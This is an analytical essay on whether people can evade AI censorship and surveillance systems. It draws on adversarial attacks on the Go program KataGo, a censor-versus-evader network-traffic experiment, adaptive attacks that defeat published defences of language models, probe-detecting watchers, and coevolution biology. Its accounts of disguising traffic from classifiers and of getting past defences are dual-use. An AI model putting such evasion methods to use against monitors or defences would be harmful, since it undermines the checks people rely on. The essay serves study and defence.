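A developer who wants to fix flaws before anyone exploits them has to do both the searching and the retraining shown in the table's two columns. One who waits for real opponents only has to retrain, because the opponents do the searching, but suffers their attacks until the retraining is finished. A regime that learns from dissidents' successes is in the second developer's position, and each success may do it little harm.

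Retraining against successful attacks assumes that the defender can recognise them. The developers of the Go program KataGo could see every lost game, but the operator of a message filter may not know that a message got through until a reviewer or informer reports it or a crowd gathers in the street.

### Learning the examples or learning the cause

Almost all the reliable attacks on KataGo used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can defeat all the attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring itself. But KataGo had to relearn its defence for each variation.

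KataGo's retraining was closer to having a cashier memorise the serial numbers of known forged banknotes, which does nothing to stop new forgeries. The rule against ending the game too soon was more like having the cashier check the watermark, which stops all forgeries until forgers learn to copy watermarks. The rule removed the cause of that failure, so attackers had to look for an entirely different flaw.

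The opponent that exploited early endings needed about 20 GPU-days of training, whereas the one that discovered the ring needed about 2,220. Part of this increase arose because the later opponent also learned to beat KataGo when KataGo looked many moves ahead. Even so, removing a cause of the weakness seems to have greatly increased the training an attack needed, which patching examples had not done.

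Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to respond to each mistake it notices by making that mistake less likely to recur. The Go results suggest that the benefit depends largely on how broadly the institution's AI generalises from each mistake. A regime that became slightly better at noticing every kind of plot after each exposure would soon be very hard to overthrow, but it would gain much less if it learned to notice only plots resembling the last one.

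The evidence applies best to defenders that learn only from examples. Nobody can tell KataGo to capture the stones inside the ring, but an operator can give a language model an instruction in ordinary words, and human reviewers can write a new rule. A censor may therefore be able to fix the cause of a failure once somebody understands it. Tseng and colleagues also think full protection may be possible in Go, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate many varied attacks for the defender to train on.

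In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations, and the defenders were free to rewrite the program. Some of the new defences worked, but other attacks kept succeeding. In the fifth and sixth generations, attackers began to target the new defence itself. A repair adds code that may have its own flaws. The researchers ran each contest only once, so the results don't show how often these outcomes occur.

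### A censor and an evader take turns

The experiment closest to AI control concerns censors that classify encrypted traffic. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) simulated a censor that uses a connection's first 30 packets to guess what kind of application it comes from. An evader tries to disguise traffic from a blocked application as traffic from a particular permitted one. It cannot test its disguises on the censor's current classifier, so it practises on its own classifiers.

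Wu and colleagues had the evader and the censor take turns retraining. The evader trained a new program to disguise its connections, and the researchers measured how often it succeeded. The censor then trained a new classifier on its original data mixed with the disguised connections, correctly labelled. The evader retrained in response, and the cycle repeated. The table shows the success rates of the best method, NetGuise, and of the strongest alternative.

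| Times the censor had retrained | NetGuise | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

The censor gained in every round, but by less each time. NetGuise's success fell by 19.6 percentage points, then by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3, so each fall was a little more than half the previous one. If that pattern continued, success would level off at about 39 per cent. The same calculation gives about 17 per cent for the alternative. Four rounds are too few to be confident of either figure, but the results suggest that the quality of the evader's method matters more than a few extra rounds of retraining.

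The censor might have done better if it had also trained on disguised traffic from earlier rounds. It used only the latest round's, whereas the Go defender kept its games from every round and could still beat all its old opponents. But the censor also knew which connections had been disguised, an advantage that a real censor would often lack.

Wu and colleagues also let the censor examine more packets from each connection. NetGuise's success fell from 82.4 per cent with 30 packets to 43.6 per cent with 50 and 26.1 per cent with 100. The first 20 extra packets helped the censor as much as four rounds of retraining. The censor lost no accuracy on undisguised traffic, scoring 97.2 with 30 packets and 97.7 with 100. The later packets helped because NetGuise had left them unchanged, so they still carried signs of the blocked application.

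However, the evader still disguised only the first 30 packets, although the censor was now looking at 100. An evader that disguised more of the connection would probably succeed more often than 26.1 per cent of the time. Longer observation also requires more memory for each connection and lets more data through before the censor can block the connection.

The censor could also ignore every feature the disguise can alter. This cut NetGuise's success to 2.7 per cent, but the classifier's score on undisguised traffic fell from 97.2 to 41.5. A classifier that poor would block a great many permitted connections.

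All these figures overstate the evader's success in one respect, because the program could see all 30 packets before it altered the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to handle each packet without seeing the later ones, its average success against a censor that had not retrained was 33.2 per cent on one set of traffic and 5.6 per cent on another, from mobile phones. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the four-round contest under this condition. If retraining reduced these rates in the same proportion as before, they would fall to about 18 and 3 per cent.

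Both sides in the dispute about AI control can therefore cite the study. Those who regard AI control as an exploitable target can point out that more than two-fifths of disguised connections still succeeded after four rounds, and that the censor's gains were shrinking. Those who expect a dominant regime to win can reply that the censor gained every time, that simply changing how long it watched did as much as all the retraining, and that evaders without foreknowledge mostly failed.

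The low success rates without foreknowledge matter more to a person trying to reach a blocked site today, because they come from the more realistic test. But that test was still a laboratory contest with few traffic types. Real censors can also use the server's address and send it test messages to find out what it is, and the study includes neither method. In another way their task is harder than the one in the study, because harmless connections vastly outnumber disguised ones on a real network. Wu and colleagues warn that a censor that tightens its classifier to catch disguises risks blocking more of the permitted applications that the disguises imitate.

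### Tests on yesterday's attacks

The result for longer observation illustrates an old problem in testing defences. Researchers who study images altered to fool classifiers came to understand it slowly, after many defences had failed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks measure which small changes to a picture push the classifier towards an error, then make those changes. Seven of the defences made this measurement useless, so the standard attacks failed, but small changes could still cause errors. Athalye and colleagues adjusted the attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

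The most successful defence was a classifier trained on new attacks generated against it throughout its training. It still identified 47 per cent of altered pictures correctly, while many of the other defences had fallen to zero or close to it. This was still far below the 95 per cent that an ordinary network achieved on unaltered pictures.

Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. The share that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without working out how an opponent would change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have defeated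 all thirteen.

A collection of old attacks is fixed, so a defence can score perfectly on it and still fail against the next opponent. Even an attack that was adaptive when it was invented becomes part of a fixed test when others reuse it unchanged. The same problem has recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of 12 published defences, although the original tests of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

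A company selling a censorship filter may likewise report that the filter catches 99 per cent of the coded posts in a test collection. That figure measures how well the filter would work if people kept using last year's codes. To learn how well it will work next year, the buyer would have to let people who know about the filter try to get past it. Dissidents can make the same mistake if they test a disguise only on an old version of the filter.

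### Who moves last

In these studies, researchers usually keep the defence fixed, let attackers adapt to it and report the result. This is the right way to find out whether a defence has flaws. It is less useful for finding out how long attackers can exploit them, because a defender can retrain the defence after seeing an attack.

In the nine-round Go contest, the defender's loss rate depends heavily on when it is measured. Just after the attackers have taken their turn, the final defender loses 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 positions per move, whereas a defender that has just retrained typically loses a few per cent. In the censor contest, Wu and colleagues always measured success after the evader's turn, so the 43.5 per cent is for a disguise that the censor has not yet seen.

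Outside the laboratory, attackers alternate between using a flaw and searching for a new one, and the defence's success depends on how long each phase lasts. If a defender takes L days to close a flaw after attackers start using it, and attackers then take S days to find the next one, they have a working method for a fraction L/(L + S) of the time. For example, if a censor needs 30 days to respond and evaders need 10 to find a new method, the evaders have a working method 75 per cent of the time. If the censor responds in 2 days and the evaders need 20, they have one about 9 per cent of the time.

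The Go experiment gives a rough idea of what L and S might be when both sides rely on machine learning. If both sides had had equal numbers of processors and had taken turns as in the nine rounds, the attackers would have had a working method only about 5 per cent of the time. A regime with more computers than its opponents would reduce that share further. The Chinese rule that major algorithm updates can trigger a security review may increase it by lengthening L, even when retraining is quick.

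Attackers may not have to wait for the defender to fix one flaw before they search for the next, though the calculation assumes they do. The final Go defender was vulnerable to at least three separately trained opponents. If retraining against the first had left the other two working, attackers who had kept those two secret could have continued immediately. People who need a method for only a day can also save it for that day, and may no longer need it by the time the regime retrains.

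A defender can try to prevent this by changing before anyone attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update themselves while an opponent is still searching. But change alone may not be enough. One of their opponents trained against 17 successive versions of KataGo over about four months and still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. KataGo had kept improving meanwhile, but its developers had not yet trained it on that opponent's games. In the terms used earlier, KataGo was shifting but not responding. A regime that updates its filters every week without learning what its opponents are trying may hinder them no more than KataGo hindered this one.

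## What coevolution experiments show when one side is held still

An experimenter who wants to separate the effect of responding to an opponent from the effect of merely changing, as KataGo did for four months, needs two contests that start alike, one of them against an opponent that cannot respond. Biologists can do this with microbes. They let one set of viruses evolve alongside bacteria that also evolve, and give another set fresh supplies of the original bacteria, which they keep in a freezer.

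### The Red Queen

The idea behind these experiments came from fossils. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen compared how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). He concluded that a group's chance of dying out does not depend on its age. If a tenth of the genera in a family die out every million years, a genus that has lasted twenty million years is as likely as a new one to die out in the next million.

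According to Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, Van Valen's explanation was that species evolve in response to one another. When one species improves, life gets harder for those it eats, infects or competes with, until they improve as well. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

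Van Valen's extinction rate is stationary, like the 20 valve failures a year, but he attributed it to opponents that never stop adapting. Fossils alone can't prove this, because random catastrophes that struck old and new groups equally would also produce a constant rate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that changes only one side.

### A virus and a frozen bacterium

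Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. They started twelve tubes, each with ten million identical bacteria and ten thousand identical viruses, and every two days they moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh broth. In six tubes, bacteria and viruses moved together, so both could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria at each transfer and replaced them with ten million of the original strain, keeping the surviving viruses. After twelve transfers they sequenced the viruses.

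| Change in the viruses | Bacteria held fixed | Bacteria coevolving |
|---|---|---|
| Average genetic distance from the original virus | 11.1 | 22.7 |
| Average number of mutated sites | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between tubes | 6% | 45% |

The extra change was concentrated in four genes, all of which probably help the virus attach to a bacterium. In one of them, the average number of mutated sites was 5.8 with coevolving bacteria and 1.0 with fixed ones. Most other genes changed about equally in both sets of tubes. Faster reproduction or less accurate DNA copying in the coevolving tubes therefore can't explain the extra change, since either would have added mutations throughout the genome.

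Viruses evolving against the fixed bacterial strain changed in much the same way in separate tubes, possibly because only a few adaptations work well against a fixed target. When the bacteria coevolved, the viruses evolved differently in each tube. Paterson and colleagues then exposed bacteria from the coevolved tubes to all the viruses. The coevolved viruses could infect some of these bacteria, though which ones differed from tube to tube, while the viruses that had adapted to the fixed strain for 24 days could infect none.

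A disguise perfected against an old copy of a filter may be useless against the current one. The experiment shows how much faster an attacker has to change when the defence responds. It doesn't show how long a fixed defence lasts, because the virus could infect the original bacteria from the start.

Coevolution between bacteria and viruses can end quickly. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews early laboratory studies, mostly of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which coevolution lasted between half a round and one and a half rounds. It stopped when bacteria appeared that the virus could not evolve to infect, generally because a mutation had altered the surface molecule to which the virus attached. Such a mutation removed something every attack needed, much as KataGo's developers did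 when they stopped it from ending games too soon, although attackers then found the ring.

Random disturbance can also slow an arms race. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, researchers alternated cultures of the same bacterium and virus between rich and poor broth. When the broth changed quickly, useful mutations spread less easily through the population. Frequent disturbances may therefore make a system adapt less well to its opponents.

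### Worms that mix their genes

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) held the attacker still instead of the defender. Their defender was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm whose hermaphrodites can either fertilise themselves or mate with males. Mating between individuals, called outcrossing, can cut a lineage's contribution to the next generation by as much as half, because males bear no young. But it combines genes from different parents, so some offspring have new combinations that may keep a parasite from infecting them.

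The researchers used five worm populations that could only fertilise themselves, five that could only outcross and five ordinary ones that could do either. They first treated all the worms with a chemical that causes mutations, to give each population some genetic variation. Each population then went through three conditions in parallel. In the control, the worms never met the harmful bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. In the second, they met bacteria from an unchanging stock in every generation. In the third, the bacteria could evolve too, and the researchers bred them only from the bodies of worms the bacteria had killed within a day, which favoured the deadliest.

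Over the first eight generations, outcrossing among the ordinary worms rose from 20 per cent to over 70 per cent with both kinds of bacteria. Worms facing the fixed bacteria then gradually returned to the control's outcrossing rate, presumably because they had adapted and no longer benefited enough from new gene combinations to make up for producing males. Worms facing the evolving bacteria kept outcrossing at a high rate until the experiment ended at generation 30. Anyone who had stopped at generation eight would have concluded that the bacteria's ability to evolve made no difference. Similarly, dissidents who meet a new filter can't tell from their first few successes whether it learns.

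The effect of coevolution was clearest in the worms that could only fertilise themselves. When the bacteria coevolved with them, their death rate more than tripled in ten generations, and all five populations died out within twenty. With the fixed bacteria, which were deadly but could not adapt, their uniform defence was enough for every population to survive thirty generations. No self-fertilising population died out in the control, and no population that could outcross died out in any condition.

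Other experiments limit how far this result extends. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection*, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) paired the same worm with a different bacterium, and outcrossing males became rarer. Males suffered more from that parasite than hermaphrodites did, so producing males made the worms more vulnerable. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing via parasite-mediated selection*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) found that a coevolving parasite has to be very harmful to keep outcrossing common. With a milder parasite, the benefit of varied offspring may not outweigh the disadvantages of producing them.

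### Crossing past, present and future

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't stop one side from evolving, but they can sometimes revive an earlier version of it. Dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* sink into pond mud, as do spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects and sterilises the fleas. Each layer of mud preserves both species as they were when it settled.

In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two sediment cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers that each covered two to four years, the oldest up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above, so the fleas faced parasites from their past, present and future. Biologists call this a *time-shift test*.

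The result of such a test depends on how hosts and parasites are coevolving. If parasites keep getting better at infecting hosts, those from the hosts' future should infect the most, as happens early in the arms race between *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus. If neither side is adapting, it should make no difference when the parasites come from. If parasites specialise in whichever hosts are common at the time, and infect them less well once they become rare, infection should be highest when hosts and parasites come from the same time.

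Infection rates did peak with contemporary parasites, which infected 65 per cent of the fleas on average, compared with 55 per cent for past parasites and 57 per cent for future ones. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons, and better than future ones in 11. The differences are modest, and they were statistically clear only in the core from which the researchers had taken three parasite samples per layer. In the other core, with one sample per layer, the pattern varied too much from layer to layer. An earlier study elsewhere, which compared samples only a year apart, had found no such effect. A simulation by Decaestecker and colleagues suggests that the effect is easy to miss, because layers that are too thick average out the cycles.

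When the researchers compared only fleas and parasites from the same layer, the infection rate showed no trend over the decades. Someone measuring only this rate every year might have concluded that neither side was changing, even though both were evolving. The parasites were also becoming more harmful, as newer ones produced more spores in each infected flea and reduced its number of offspring by more.

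The same test would work on a censor. A researcher would need several years of posts and the versions of the filter used in those years. Suppose the filter has deleted about 80 per cent of critical posts every year. If last year's filter also catches 80 per cent of this year's posts, the steady figure probably comes from people who haven't changed how they write. If it catches only 50 per cent, people have changed how they write and the filter has been updated to keep up. The Go defender from the nine-round contest kept its old games, so it would show steady improvement, the first of the three patterns. If operators retrain a filter only on recent posts, it might stop catching old slang, and people could then use that slang again.

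### One immune memory or forty-eight

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and destroys matching DNA. A virus can escape a stored piece with a single mutation in the matching stretch, so van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, were surprised that a virus infecting the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* died out within five days. Against a strain whose CRISPR system the researchers had disabled, the virus survived in all six tubes for 30 days.

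The researchers suspected that the bacteria were safe because different cells had stored different pieces of viral DNA. They isolated 48 immune strains, grew them alone or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48, and added a billion viruses to each culture. Within two days, viruses had evolved to overcome the immunity of 43 of the 48 strains grown alone. Such viruses appeared less often in mixtures with more strains, and the researchers found none in the mixtures of 24 and 48. In the 48-strain mixtures, the virus quickly died out every time.

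Two obstacles probably combine here. Suppose each successful infection releases 30 viruses, and each of these enters one cell at random. In a culture of one strain, a virus that escapes the strain's immunity multiplies thirtyfold at every step. In a mixture of 48 strains, it can infect only one cell in 48, so its 30 offspring cause about 0.6 new infections on average and the line dies out. To infect a second strain, it would need a second mutation. If one virus in ten million can escape any given stored piece, a billion viruses include about 100 that can, but the chance that any of them can escape two given pieces is about one in 100,000.

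A mixture of 48 strains might also do well because it happens to contain one strain that the virus cannot overcome. van Houte and colleagues checked this by comparing each mixture with its best member grown alone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent, so the variety itself was protecting them.

This is good evidence both that a defender can shut down an attacker's search and that uniform defences are weak. Both conclusions depend on how many different defences there really are. A virus with an added gene that blocks the CRISPR system itself persisted whether the bacteria had one stored piece among them or 48. The strains stored different pieces but used them with the same machinery, so they shared a weakness. Filters with different word lists might share a weakness in the same way if they all run on one language model.

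Variety can also help attackers. *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution* (Broniewski, Meaden and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer populations of the same bacterium evolved CRISPR immunity when the viruses attacking them were genetically diverse.

Variety is especially effective against a virus because a virus can't choose which cell to enter and dies if it enters the wrong one. Suppose 48 platforms each had their own filter and a disguise got past only one of them. A person who knew which one would post there, and anyone else could try platforms at random. If a failed attempt meant only a deleted post, someone guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 48 tries. They would almost certainly be caught first if each failure meant arrest. Separate filters therefore protect a regime much better when it punishes failed attempts,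 or when a message has to pass several filters to reach its readers.

### Running for life and running for dinner

In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) asked which side of an arms race should pull ahead. According to their *life–dinner principle*, a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, but a fox that loses one loses only a meal. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and they should end up better at escaping than foxes are at catching them.

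The argument sounds conclusive, but it moves from the cost of one chase to the course of evolution. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put it into a mathematical model and found that it often fails. They measured the strength of selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in the chase. Let p be the share of attacks that succeed. If rabbits die from foxes at a rate k and from everything else at a rate m, the strength of selection on rabbits works out as

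k / (p(k + m)).

If foxes die from failed hunting at a rate s and from everything else at a rate n, the strength of selection on foxes is

s / (p(s + n)).

The strength of selection on each side depends on the share of deaths that the contest causes. If foxes cause a fifth of rabbit deaths, and hunger from failed hunts causes two-fifths of fox deaths, selection is twice as strong on the foxes. Rabbits usually far outnumber foxes, so any one rabbit seldom meets a fox and is more likely to die of something else. Biologists call this the *rare-enemy principle*, which Dawkins also proposed. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds only if all else is equal.

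A dissident has more at stake in a single coded post than the censor does, because a post that fails may put its author in prison for years, while one that succeeds does the censor very little harm. But most citizens seldom have anything to hide from the censor and have little reason to learn how to evade it, whereas the censor's engineers work on the problem every day. A ruler who expects to be overthrown if censorship fails also has his life at stake.

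Applying the principle to people raises another difficulty. High stakes speed up the evolution of rabbits because slow rabbits die and fast ones breed. A frightened person can choose not to try, and many Weibo users told Chen, Xie and colleagues that they censored themselves. Greater danger may therefore lead to fewer attempts at evasion rather than better ones.

### Microbes and governments

Evolution finds solutions through enormous numbers of random changes, nearly all of which fail. In van Houte's cultures, a change that works once in ten million tries would have turned up about 100 times in the first dose of virus. A thousand dissidents making ten random attempts each would have about one chance in a thousand of finding it, and many of them might be imprisoned before they finished. AI control would therefore be safe from people if they could search only as viruses do.

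Unlike viruses, people can search deliberately. A virus that needs two mutations gains almost nothing from the first alone, which is why mixed bacteria are so hard to beat, but a person who understands two filters can design a message that passes both. People can also share a discovery with strangers within hours, as the man who copied bank cards did with other criminals, while a useful mutation spreads mainly to the virus's descendants. And people can keep a method secret until they need it. Mixed defences like those that defeated a virus might therefore delay an organised group much less, unless the regime could also stop the group's members from talking to one another.

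Regimes differ from bacteria at least as much, because they could respond much faster than anything in these experiments. Resistant bacteria need many generations to outbreed the others before a population is safe, whereas a government can have a new filter running everywhere the day after it decides to change it. It can also buy a filter that has already worked abroad.

Nothing forces a government to respond well when people try to get past its filter. The self-fertilising worms that failed to adapt died out within twenty generations, so only the populations that could keep up remained. A ministry with a poor filter, by contrast, may keep its budget for decades, especially if its officials report that the filter works. The Red Queen hypothesis describes species that have survived by adapting, but a government's survival doesn't show that it has adapted. It may still be in power because it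 has an army, or because few people have yet tried to get past its filter.

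## Whether dissidents can afford to search

People may leave flaws in a censor's filter undiscovered because looking for them is dangerous. An opponent does more harm than chance only after learning something about the defence, and much of that learning comes from failed attempts. A person who tests the filter may go to prison after one failure, whereas a program that plays Go against KataGo can lose a million games and keep playing.

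### Attempts, feedback, survival and a way to tell others

Someone searching for a flaw needs enough attempts, feedback on whether each one worked, the ability to survive failures, and a way to tell others about a success.

The programs that attacked KataGo had all of these. They played as many games as the researchers would pay for, received every result, lost nothing when beaten, and passed on what they had learned to later versions. Other laboratory attackers lacked some of these but had substitutes. A virus that enters an immune bacterium dies, but van Houte and colleagues used a billion viruses at a time. The program that disguised network traffic could not test its disguises on the censor's current classifier, so it trained against its own classifiers.

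Dissidents are usually short of all four. A person can post only so many odd messages before someone notices. Feedback is often poor. WeChat, for example, blocked the joke about Xi and immortality but still showed it on the sender's desktop. Law adds that another user then tested the same phrase and confirmed that the platform was blocking it, so people can sometimes recover the missing feedback by sending more forbidden messages. Telling others about a flaw is also risky, because once a million people know about it, the censors do too. A flaw known only to ten friends may last much longer, but nobody else can use it.

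### Two hundred captures for one success

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a flaw and a 20 per cent chance of getting the person caught, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Someone who keeps trying until one or the other happens will make about five attempts on average. The chance of finding a flaw before being caught is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.2), or about 0.5 per cent.

If a thousand people try this independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. On average, five people find a flaw and the police catch the other 995. Other people benefit from these successes only if they hear about them. If people tried one at a time and stopped after the first success, the police would catch about 200 on average.

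The calculation so far assumes that the regime learns nothing from each capture. Suppose instead that each capture cuts the success rate of all later probes by 1 per cent, because the police question the prisoner and engineers adjust the filter. The first searcher has a 0.5 per cent chance, the second 0.495 per cent, the third 0.49 per cent, and so on. However many people try, these chances add up to no more than about 0.5. The chance that anyone succeeds therefore levels off at about 39 per cent (1 − e^(−0.5)), and a million people would have almost the same chance as a thousand. If each capture cuts the success rate by 5 per cent, the sum is 0.1 and the chance that anyone succeeds stays below about 10 per cent.

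In general, the limit is roughly

1 − e^(−s/(cd)),

where s is the chance that a probe succeeds, c is the chance that it leads to capture, and d is the share by which each capture cuts later success rates. The limit is very sensitive to c. If only 2 per cent of probes led to capture, the two limits would be 99 and 63 per cent instead of 39 and 10, because the regime would have far fewer captures to learn from for each success.

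These limits also assume that the regime learns as much, proportionally, from each capture as from the one before. If the lessons instead become less useful, so that after k captures the success rate has fallen to 1/(1 + 0.01k) of its original level, the first capture still cuts the rate by about 1 per cent, but the chances no longer add up to a fixed limit. The searchers have about a 70 per cent chance of a success by the time the police have caught 1,000 of them, and about 90 per cent by 10,000. The Go experiments suggest that d can be close to zero when a defender learns only specific examples, whereas a regime that removes the cause of each failure would have a much higher d.

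The example also assumes that the regime learns from each capture before the next person tries. If a thousand people each try once on the same day, the regime has no time to learn. They would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and about 200 of them would be captured. An unlimited number of people trying one after another would have only a 39 per cent chance, so a regime has particular reason to fear many people losing their caution at once.

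Other changes to the assumptions favour the regime. It may learn from the posts it deletes even if it arrests nobody. If every failed probe cut later success rates by 1 per cent, the limit would be about 10 per cent whether or not anyone went to prison. Fear may also keep people from making a first attempt, as in the model by Daymude and colleagues. On the other hand, the example treats probes as blind guesses, and a thoughtful person's tenth attempt should be better than the first. The figures of 0.1 and 20 per cent are invented, and people outside a censor's office are unlikely to know the real ones.

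### Watching for people who probe

Someone trying to find out what a filter will and won't block tends to send many slightly different versions of the same thing. Each version may look harmless, but the series can expose the sender.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) tested defences that look for such series. The attackers tried to alter small pictures so that a classifier would put them in a chosen wrong category. They could send up to 5,000 queries per picture and saw only the category that came back. About half of all queries came from harmless users. The defence had access to the content of queries but not the identity of the senders. It could return the classifier's actual answer or substitute its second choice, which deprives an attacker of reliable feedback.

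The researchers tested two standard search methods, BAGS and HSJA, each in its ordinary form and in a form that learned from experience how to search and avoid detection.

| Attacker | Watcher | Success with BAGS | Success with HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Fixed rule | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed rule | 93% | 85% |
| Learning | Trained, then held fixed | 30% | 2% |
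| Learning | Learning, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for the watcher | 0% | 1% |

The fixed rule worked very well until the attackers could learn. Judging it by its results against attackers that couldn't learn would repeat the mistake researchers made when they tested defences on old attacks. But the trained watcher held off most learning attackers, even when the researchers did not update it. The classifier underneath was as easy to fool as before, so this is some of the best evidence that a defender can make flaws not worth searching for, even without fixing them.

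The result was weaker on pictures of handwritten digits, where learning attackers succeeded 39 and 36 per cent of the time against the trained watcher. Those using BAGS did better against the trained watcher than against the fixed rule.

The watcher barely reduced accuracy for harmless users. The system classified 91.7 per cent of their pictures correctly without it and at least 91.3 per cent with it. But on a platform that handled a billion messages a day, even a loss of 0.1 percentage points would mean a million more wrong answers daily. That matters little if an error only misplaces a reply, but a great deal if the police visit everyone the watcher suspects.

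When the attackers in this experiment were detected, they only received a misleading answer and could try again. Dissidents who are detected may lose their freedom, and the authorities may be watching them before they begin. Geedge Networks, a Beijing company that sells censorship equipment, has worked on a system for such monitoring in Xinjiang, where China has kept Uyghurs and other minorities under intense control. The system alerts the authorities when selected people use a tool to get around censorship, change a SIM card, make an international call or enter a designated area, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The number of safe attempts may therefore range from none for someone selected for monitoring to many for someone who hasn't been.

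### Rotating the defence

A defender can also make searching less useful by changing what there is to find. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) models a computer that switches between operating systems. An attack on any one system takes about 25 rounds to develop, and the attacker must get in three rounds in a row before gaining anything. An attack on one system may work on another if their code is similar.

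The defender either picks at random from five operating systems or rotates in a fixed order through three chosen to be as different as possible. Four of the five are versions of Linux and share much of their code. The fifth, FreeBSD, is so different that an attack on any of the others works on it less than 4 per cent of the time.

Attackers began to succeed against the random schedule after about 40 rounds, when they could have two attacks ready and also use them on similar systems. They gained little against the fixed rotation until about round 75, when they could have all three attacks, because FreeBSD came up every third round and they had to prepare for it. The rotation therefore worked better in contests of 75 rounds, but the random schedule worked better in contests of 125 because attackers could not predict which system they would face.

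Attackers did better in longer contests under both schedules, so changing the defence delayed them but didn't stop them. But the defender in this model never learns from an attack, and the attackers can see which system is running and lose nothing by failing, so dissidents would probably find a rotating filter harder to deal with than these attackers did. A varied rotation might still be enough for a regime that needs to get through one tense fortnight, though not necessarily for one that wants to rule for decades.

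### Photographs that have to fool every later model

If the regime keeps records, a person who finds a flaw in today's model is safe only if their message or picture also passes every later model that examines it. In that case, the worked example is too optimistic, because it treats anyone who finds a flaw as safe.

The clearest evidence comes from tools for protecting photographs. The best known, Fawkes, makes tiny changes to a picture before its owner posts it. If a company later collects the altered pictures and trains a face-recognition model on them, the model should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in unaltered photographs. *Fawkes* (2020) reported 100 per cent success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++.

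Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model failed to recognise people protected by the tools 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. They then ran the tools on other people's pictures and trained the model to match the altered versions with the originals, after which it recognised protected people as reliably as everyone else.

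The model's owner didn't need to know about the tools to defeat them. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 failed against a model published the month before, and LowKey failed against a model built on a system released the same month as LowKey. People also couldn't recover by switching to a better tool. The updated Fawkes alone could fool one model every time, but when half of someone's pictures had been altered with the original Fawkes and half with the update, that model made errors in only 6 per cent of cases, because it could learn from the older half. Even one unaltered picture online greatly weakened the protection.

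Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because the user acts only once while the model's owner can keep adapting. Adding a secret random element to each person's alterations might stop the owner from training against them, but would not protect against a better model. Users also can't see the model, so they never learn whether the protection worked.

Altering pictures can itself expose people. A detector trained on altered pictures found 99.8 per cent of them, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were altered. The police could use such a detector to look for people with something to hide.

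The same problem affects written messages. Suppose that someone searches an archive with a new model each year, and that each search has a 10 per cent chance of decoding a given message that all earlier searches missed. The message then has about a 35 per cent chance of remaining undetected for ten years. If its author wrote five such messages and the chances were independent, all five would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of remaining undetected. The true figure would probably lie between these two, because a model that can decode one of a person's messages is likely to decode the others.

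Records of people's movements also last. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* describes a commercial tool that can search location records from up to 500 million phones and other mobile devices, going back as far as three years. Someone the authorities start to suspect today may therefore have to explain a walk they took long ago.

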